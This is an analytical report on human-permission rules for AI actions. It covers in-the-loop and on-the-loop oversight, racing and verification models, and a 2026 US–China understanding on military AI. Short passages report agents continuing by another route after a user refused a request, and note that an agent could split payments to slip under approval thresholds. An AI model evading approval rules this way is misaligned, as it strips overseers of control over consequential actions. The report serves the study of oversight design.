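# International agreements on human permission for AI actions, and whether competition allows them

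## What a permission rule is and who would have to accept it

A permission rule forbids an AI system from taking a specified kind of action until a person approves it. Armies apply such rules to some of their weapons, and AI companies build them into agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An international agreement would hold rivals to the same rules, whether they are states arming against each other or companies selling competing products. Governments have begun to discuss this, most recently in the US–China understanding of November 2026 on military AI. But most permission rules still apply only within single organisations, which can change them when they like.

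Suppose a company's AI agent proposes, at two in the morning, to pay a new supplier four million dollars. Under one arrangement, the agent prepares the transfer and waits for a finance officer to approve it. If the officer is asleep, no money moves. Under another, the agent notifies the officer that it will pay in ten minutes unless someone stops it, so if the officer is asleep, the payment goes through. Under a third, the agent pays and records the payment in a log that an auditor reads on Friday. The auditor can change the settings or try to recover the money, but cannot prevent the payment. The amount and the software are the same in each case, but the effect of a person doing nothing differs. The same arrangements could apply to a military strike, though a later review could not undo it.

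### In the loop, on the loop, and approval in name only

With a **human in the loop**, the system waits for a person's approval before each action. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Patriot air-defence batteries are a military example of a human in the loop. They can select targets themselves, but a person must press a "Confirm" button before they fire, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American autonomous weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous even if it has a human on the loop who can override it.

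A veto also gives people less control than it appears to. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in a design standard that people cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it, and that less active involvement may slow their responses in an emergency. This is a problem for the person on the loop, who has little to do for most of the shift but must act quickly when an emergency comes.

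Both terms depend on which decision is meant. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop when identifying a hostile aircraft and deciding to launch, but the missile then finds and homes in on the target with its own radar, with no human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes the same point in *The End of the Loop* with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car and on the loop of keeping its distance. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute, and would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, published a similar complaint with a different conclusion. It argued that talk of loops wrongly implies continuous oversight, and that what matters is the judgment people exercise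 before they deploy the weapon. Diplomats have argued over such wording for years in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A permission rule therefore has to name the decision that needs a person, such as a particular payment or target, and not just require a person somewhere in the process.

Even a rule that names the decision can fail, because people may give only **nominal approval**, meaning that they approve without the time, information or authority to refuse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents encourage this. Users stop reading repeated requests ("approval fatigue"), cannot follow the long, fast-growing record of what the agent did, and lose the skills needed to spot errors as they stop using them. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, but other work also suggests that user review can fail. *Don't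 Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request gave too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

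Government rules may do no better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded in 2022 that people generally could not perform the roles the policies gave them. His conclusion is about the policies as written, not how often overseers fail in practice.

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in any permission rule. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions that agents took through the company's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper bound. In its coding product, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent of theirs. The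 experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

This argument has some merit, but software is an easy case, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, also cautions that a habit of clicking "allow" may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Anthropic's data also offers some support for the other side, since only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A rule that covered only those actions would rarely interrupt people, and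 might leave them with enough attention to read what they approve.

### Four choices in every permission rule

Somebody has to decide which actions count as consequential. One approach is to judge by the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Another approach is to list sectors. *The International Community's Need for Human Oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, in the Michigan Journal of International Law, proposes a treaty that would cover employment, education and law enforcement. Exemptions matter as much as the definition. For example, the Department of Defense exempts cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles from its directive.

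Any such line can be evaded, deliberately or not. If payments above one million dollars need approval, an agent can make five payments of $800,000 without approval. The central observation of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Agents can also get around refusals. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

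A permission rule must also specify **who may approve** an action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can play, from operator, who does most of the planning, to approver and finally observer. Under its definition, the user may itself be an AI, and in multi-agent systems it commonly is. A rule that requires "user approval" could therefore let one AI approve another's work. A rule that requires a person's approval still has to specify which person, because a junior clerk who would be fired for delaying a payment has no real authority to refuse, even if they have it formally.

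The third choice is **how much the approver must know**. The Department of Defense asks for displays that trained operators readily understand, that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and that give feedback on the system's status. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which the Michigan Journal of International Law article takes as its model for a treaty, went further. It would have required overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard or stop the system.

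Such knowledge takes time to acquire, and designers look for ways to reduce that time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start instead of each step. This saves the user's attention for the decision that matters most. But the user must also assume that the agent will follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues list this assumption among the shortcuts that lead experienced programmers to miss errors.

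Last, the rule must specify **what happens when the link to the approver fails**. This is easy for the payment: the agent waits, and the company perhaps owes a late fee. For a weapon, it is the hardest of the four to settle. If a drone must break off whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. If it may carry on alone, jamming removes the human, and the rule lapses in the very battles it was meant for. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. War on the Rocks presents the prospect of fighting in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications as a reason autonomous weapons are becoming critical. Competitive pressure, meaning the expected loss to a state or company that accepts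 a limit its rivals do not keep, is probably greatest here.

### The forms an agreement can take

A **binding treaty** creates duties under international law. Negotiators agree on a text, and states sign it. Signing usually does not bind a state to the treaty's terms until the state also ratifies it under its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The treaty enters into force once it meets a condition set in its text, normally a certain number of ratifications, and it then binds only the states that have ratified it. Drafters can also name particular states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. This protects states from being bound while a major rival is not, but it gives each named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 such states and has never entered into force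 because some of them have not ratified it.

A **political commitment** is a public promise by governments that creates no legal duty. It needs no ratification, so governments can make one quickly. Even so, some governments decline to make one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that 63 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on military AI in 2024, while China, India and Israel attended the summit but declined to endorse it.

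**National law** binds people and companies within one country, and courts can enforce it. The American weapons directive is instead an internal rule that the Department of Defense wrote for itself, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would put the directive's review process into statute, require records of target selection and a means of terminating an attack, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Although the draft would tighten the rules for autonomous weapons, it also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

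A permission rule can also be a **company policy**. Anthropic, for example, lets users of its Claude apps mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. A company can introduce such a setting in one software update and remove it in the next. Governments sometimes try to influence these policies without legislating. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Singapore's framework for AI agents, which recommends that organisations define checkpoints that require a person's approval.

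These forms build on one another. States ratify treaties, but companies build most AI systems, so a treaty on civilian AI would work only through national laws that bind the companies. The companies would then have to design products that keep users from switching off the approvals. A permission rule therefore needs acceptance from states, companies and users, and the usage data suggest that users' acceptance can't be assumed.

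### Limits on action and limits on development

A permission rule limits what an AI system may do. Other proposals limit which systems anyone may build, for example by capping the compute (the chips and processing time) used to train a model, or by banning a type of weapon. The two kinds of limit are separable because, as Feng and colleagues argue, autonomy is a design decision distinct from capability. A developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult a person before each step.

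In practice, proposals often combine them. Palayer and Bruun report that many states favour a two-tier agreement on autonomous weapons that would prohibit some types and restrict the use of the rest. The Department of Defense does something similar unilaterally. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second high-level approval before fielding, but these approvals are not repeated for each shot.

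A limit on AI action is quick to undo, which is the reason to combine it with a limit on development. Anthropic found that existing models can handle more autonomy than their users grant them. Whoever owns such a system can drop the approval step and have an unrestricted system the same day, whereas a state that never built one would need months or years. A limit on action is weaker still for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot oblige those who download them to keep the approval step. But a limit on development blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones, so it is likely to meet more resistance.

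### Acceptance, verification and regulatory lag

Whether rivals would accept a permission rule depends on how much it would slow them down and how much it would protect them. *Reentering the Loop*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, says states will take humans out of the loop if their survival depends on it. But it also describes a Cold War nuclear launch that a Russian officer narrowly averted by refusing to go along. A state may want a person in its own loop, and in its enemy's, out of self-interest.

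Verification, or checking whether another party is keeping an agreement, is difficult because whether a weapon needs human permission may depend on a setting. The Department of Defense already provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and such a weapon looks the same from outside in either mode. A log of approvals doesn't show by itself whether a person considered each decision or approved it as a formality.

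Regulatory lag is the time between a capability coming into use and a rule for it taking effect. Palayer and Bruun noted that after more than a decade of talks, states had still not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Anthropic's coding agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Voluntary guidance can change at closer to that speed, but no organisation has to follow it. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that Singapore launched its voluntary framework in January 2026 and had updated it twice by the end of June.

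## A model of rivals deciding whether to keep a permission rule

Suppose two states of similar strength each require a person to approve every strike that their AI systems propose. Each state can keep or drop this rule, but must choose without seeing the other's choice. A state that drops the rule alone can act faster than its rival. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, and both risk a machine starting a war by mistake. The table gives one state's payoff in each case, and the rival faces the same numbers.

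| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the rule** | 6 | −2 |
| **Drop the rule** | 10 | 0 |

Each state does better by dropping the rule, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival keeps the rule, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival drops it. So both states drop the rule and get 0, although both would have got 6 by keeping it. This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar matrix to set out the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, then rejects it. It argues that racing isn't in a state's own interest, because it adds to the risks and makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, the payoffs in the table are wrong.

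Changing one payoff can turn the game into an **assurance game**, in which each side keeps the rule if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose a single unsupervised system creates most of the risk of accidental war, so the first state to drop the rule brings that risk on itself. Dropping the rule alone might then be worth 5 instead of 10. A state would now keep the rule if its rival kept it, since 6 is better than 5. It would still drop the rule if its rival dropped it, because the danger would exist anyway and waiting for approval would only slow the state down.

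Let q be the probability a state assigns to its rival keeping the rule. Keeping the rule is then worth 6q − 2(1 − q) on average and dropping it is worth 5q, so keeping it is better when q is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint would therefore drop the rule if each thought the other only 60 percent likely to keep it. A political commitment could be enough to prevent this, since it might raise each state's confidence in the other. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not help, because each state would rather drop the rule even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

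The danger of the technology partly determines which game rivals are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what is safe. The firms race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but they cannot keep racing forever when it is high enough. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both stable, as in the assurance game.

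Some evidence suggests that people behave conditionally in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so and, less consistently, if they had fallen behind. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

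### How likely detection has to be

An agreement can make the rule worth keeping even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that cheats are caught often enough. Let G be what a state gains from undetected cheating, compared with complying, and let L be what it loses if the rival detects the cheating and drops the rule too. If the chance of detection is p, a cheat can expect to gain (1 − p)G and lose pL. Complying pays when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain, which rearranges to:

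p > G / (G + L)

In the table above, G is 4 (10 minus 6) and L is 6 (6 minus 0), so the chance of detection has to exceed 4/10, or 40 percent. Verification can therefore deter cheating even if it is more likely to miss a violation than to detect it.

A larger speed advantage raises the threshold. If L stays at 6, a G of 9 requires a 60 percent chance of detection, a G of 24 requires 80 percent, and a G of 54 requires 90 percent. The threshold also rises if L falls, which could happen if the rival finds out too late to respond effectively. If G is 4 and L is 1, the threshold is 80 percent. Each state has its own G and L, and the agreement is stable only if the condition holds for both.

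False alarms raise the threshold. Suppose monitoring wrongly flags a complying state with probability f, and the rival then drops the rule as it would after real cheating. Complying now carries an expected loss of fL, and the threshold becomes (G + fL)/(G + L). A false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises it from 40 to 46 percent. False alarms seem likely with a permission rule, since an action that a person approved quickly may be hard to tell from one that a machine took without permission.

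For companies, the penalty may come from customers. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores safety may be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If skipping approvals would raise a company's profit from 10 to 14, the gain G is 4 and the loss L is 10, so a 29 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter it, provided customers do leave.

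Monitoring also has costs, which limit how much of it states will accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to restrain AI development. In the model, the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance grows over time, and voluntary cooperation breaks down once that monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response both postpone that point. Technical checks on chips or approval records might make monitoring cheaper and detection more likely.

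### More rivals, more hostility, more information

States can keep a permission rule in part, for instance by requiring approval for some strikes and not others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which caution is a matter of degree. States deciding how much of a permission rule to keep face similar incentives.

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For a permission rule, s could stand for the share of consequential actions that wait for a person's permission.

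A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, a team can gain little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. By symmetry, all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

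With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, this gives s = 0.5, which means a 50 percent risk of disaster. With five such teams, the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two. In this case, reducing either the enmity or the number of teams lowers the risk.

More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

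Some of these results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose complete safety, so the risk of disaster the teams accept doesn't change who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when capabilities are public. For two fully hostile teams with μ = 1, the payoff is 1/6, compared with 1/2 if a rule bound both to complete safety. Both teams should therefore want such a rule before they know who is ahead. Once they know, a fully hostile team that is behind gains nothing from the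 rule, because it regards losing as no better than disaster.

This depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with a probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose one state has a lead of 0.1. It wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large improvement in the odds.

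Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when rivals know how close they are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning that information can increase risk holds mainly for races in which a small lead is decisive.

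The paper illustrates this with two historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed that it was behind, and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. In the other example, information sped up a race. The Americans had not been hurrying to win it, but they learned from the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, that they were narrowly behind. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they test the model only weakly because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

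In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption fits permission rules poorly, because an unsupervised weapon could start a war whichever side it belongs to. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's safety also counted, the risk went up, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

### Inspections that reveal too much

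Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, even if detection makes agreements possible, states may keep inspectors out because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how the base is laid out and defended, which would help an attacker.

In the model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Much like the threshold above, the level required depends on how quickly the state could arm and how much power it would gain. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a 40 percent chance of detection, but the most intrusive inspections that a state can safely allow would provide only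 30 percent. Then no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have helped his enemies remove him.

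Negotiators can sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing too many military secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it was armed. In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty provided for a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

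The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't mean that this trade-off explains 40 percent of all arming. The trade-off would probably apply to a permission rule too. To confirm that a person approves each target, an inspector might want to see target lists, approval times and the conditions under which a system may act alone, all of which an enemy planning an attack would also want to see.

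In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the trade-off is worst for technologies that are widely used in both the armed forces and the economy, and whose military and civilian uses are hard for an observer to distinguish. Verification then requires closer inspection because the uses look alike, and that inspection exposes more secrets because the technology is so widely used. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

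Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear facilities are few and isolated, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. Of the 24 weapons technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied, five fell into the dead zone at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology and biotechnology. Only biotechnology produced an agreement in that period, and that agreement has no verification protocol.

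They also explain one of Coe and Vaynman's cases differently, although Vaynman co-wrote both papers. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the early 1970s. The earlier paper attributes the change to better spy satellites, while the later one puts more weight on the move of military missiles into underground silos. Space rockets stayed on open launch pads, so the two became easy to tell apart. If this is right, the design of a technology can make an agreement possible even if inspectors' tools stay the same.

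Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because a system's purpose may be visible only in its code and because AI will be part of so many other products. This is plausible but goes beyond their evidence, because their data set leaves out technologies that merely improve other weapons, as AI often does.

They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, and monitor the effects of rivals' actions. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. A permission rule regulates behaviour, but a strike looks the same whether or not a human approved it, so monitoring effects would work better for a rule that banned certain strikes altogether.

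### When speed is worth less than it seems

The original table leaves out the harm a state can suffer from its own AI's mistakes when the AI acts without permission, as when an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly aircraft. Suppose such mistakes lower a state's payoff by 5 whenever it drops the rule, whatever its rival does. Dropping the rule is then worth 5 if the rival keeps it and −5 if the rival drops it, while keeping it is still worth 6 and −2. Each state would keep the rule even if the other dropped it, so they would need neither a treaty nor inspectors.

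If the errors lower a state's payoff by just 3, it would drop the rule only if its rival kept it. If they lower it by 1, the prisoner's dilemma returns, and deterring cheating requires a 30 percent chance of detection. If they don't lower it at all, the required chance is 40 percent again. As autonomous systems become more reliable, states lose their selfish reason to keep the rule and need more verification to deter cheating. They would be sensible to agree on the verification early, while they still give up little by complying.

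Who is harmed by a failure matters a great deal. In the main model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the player who skips safety precautions, which favours restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, the weaker side also holds back voluntarily in some cases. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker side is not very capable, the weaker side doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

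The incentives are worse when everyone shares the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger they create. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a rule binding all of them would stretch it to 69 months. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under the shared rule. Similarly, a company that kept a permission rule alone might avoid its own accidents but do little to prevent its rivals'.

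Even private risk may deter people less than the arithmetic implies. In the experiment described above, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk of a setback that players could bring on themselves. Players chose unsafe development at least as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Governments may weigh such risks more carefully than participants in an experiment, but the result is a reason not to rely on self-interest alone.

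The table also assumes that the faster side gains a lot. This is probably true of missile defence, where waiting for a person's approval could let the missile hit. It is much less true of a strike on a bridge, where approval adds a few minutes to days of planning. If the speed advantage is worth 1 instead of 4, the required chance of detection falls from 40 percent to 14 percent. A rule that covers only slow decisions is therefore easier to sustain, although it leaves out the fights in which machines are most likely to act alone.

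States' beliefs about whether speed is decisive may matter as much as whether it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut safety because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, even if the state itself does not. Two governments could both doubt that removing human approval would win them a war, and still remove it because each expects the other to.

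## The United States and China on human control of military AI

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders had met the day before in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The United States and China are the most important rivals to include in any shared permission rule for military AI, and this was the closest they had come to a general one. But Bessent described the agreement in three different ways in a single television interview, and China's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions.

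### From Geneva to Lima

The two governments began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, separately from the weapons talks there. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses, but the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The United States also seems to have wanted to manage security risks, whereas Geopolitechs argued in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

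That September, at a summit in Seoul, the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action on military AI, and China declined to. The blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. It is a political commitment and would not have legally bound China.

Two months later China accepted a narrower version of the same idea. Joe Biden, then US president, met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government included the same point in its own summary. China therefore probably objected in Seoul to another part of the blueprint, or to joining a text that other countries had drafted, rather than to human control of nuclear weapons.

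The Lima wording covers only the final decision. Suppose an AI early-warning system reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a person has made the decision, as the Lima wording requires, but the approval may be nominal because the president relied on the system's report with no time to check it. The Seoul wording would also require people to control the warning system, because the warning informs the decision.

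### The September dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

Official talks then stopped for more than two years, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls remarkable given the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and officials planned a round for mid-September. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier talks. The Treasury neither commands troops nor specialises in testing AI models, so other agencies would have to carry out much of what it agreed. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process"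 unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but late the next day the White House published a list of outcomes in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two of these were a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the White House reported that China had agreed to use it.

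China's account of the same talks differed. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua did not mention an incident channel and continued to call the technology AI.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on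 "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, published as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), contains no reference to AI, and so omits the one commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that the United States and China had already made in Lima. Repeating that commitment would have added little legal force. Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

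### What Bessent's wordings cover

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

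These would have very different effects if they were rules. The table applies each of them, and the Lima wording, to six actions an AI system might take without human involvement.

| Action | Lima: "decision to use nuclear weapons" | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear strike | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
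| Starting an air war | Free | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Shutting down a city's power by cyberattack | Free | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Hitting one vehicle in a campaign that a general has ordered | Free | Covered | Probably free | Free |
| Shooting down an incoming missile | Free | Covered | Probably free | Free |
| Choosing a route for a supply truck | Free | Covered | Free | Free |

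No army could literally follow a requirement for human involvement in "any military decisions", because it would cover even decisions about supply trucks. The requirement would also conflict with the American weapons directive, which allows autonomous weapons, unless the commander who activates a weapon counts as involved in everything it does afterwards.

"Major military actions" is more practical, but it lets each side decide what is major. If an attack on one vehicle does not count as major, a machine could perhaps make 500 such attacks in a night without breaking the rule.

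The wording about launching an operation is the narrowest of the three because it covers only the start. Under it, a general could order an offensive on Monday and let machines choose every target until Friday. Political leaders and commanders already decide when major operations begin, so the rule would forbid almost nothing that armies now do.

The wordings also differ in how much they require a person to do. A human on the loop is "involved," and so, arguably, is an analyst who checked the target data last week. "Not autonomous" could require more, because a ban on autonomy as the American directive defines it would require a human in the loop. Bessent's broadest wording therefore requires the least of the person, and none of the three expressly requires anyone's permission.

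Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. A rule about SI in that sense would not apply to any weapon now in service. Bessent clearly meant AI in general, but a government that wanted to avoid the rule could insist on the usual meaning.

### What the two governments have confirmed

China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting has one sentence on AI, after cooperation on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. In the English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), has the same sentence. Neither version mentions military decisions. *Trump Rejects Global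 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism.

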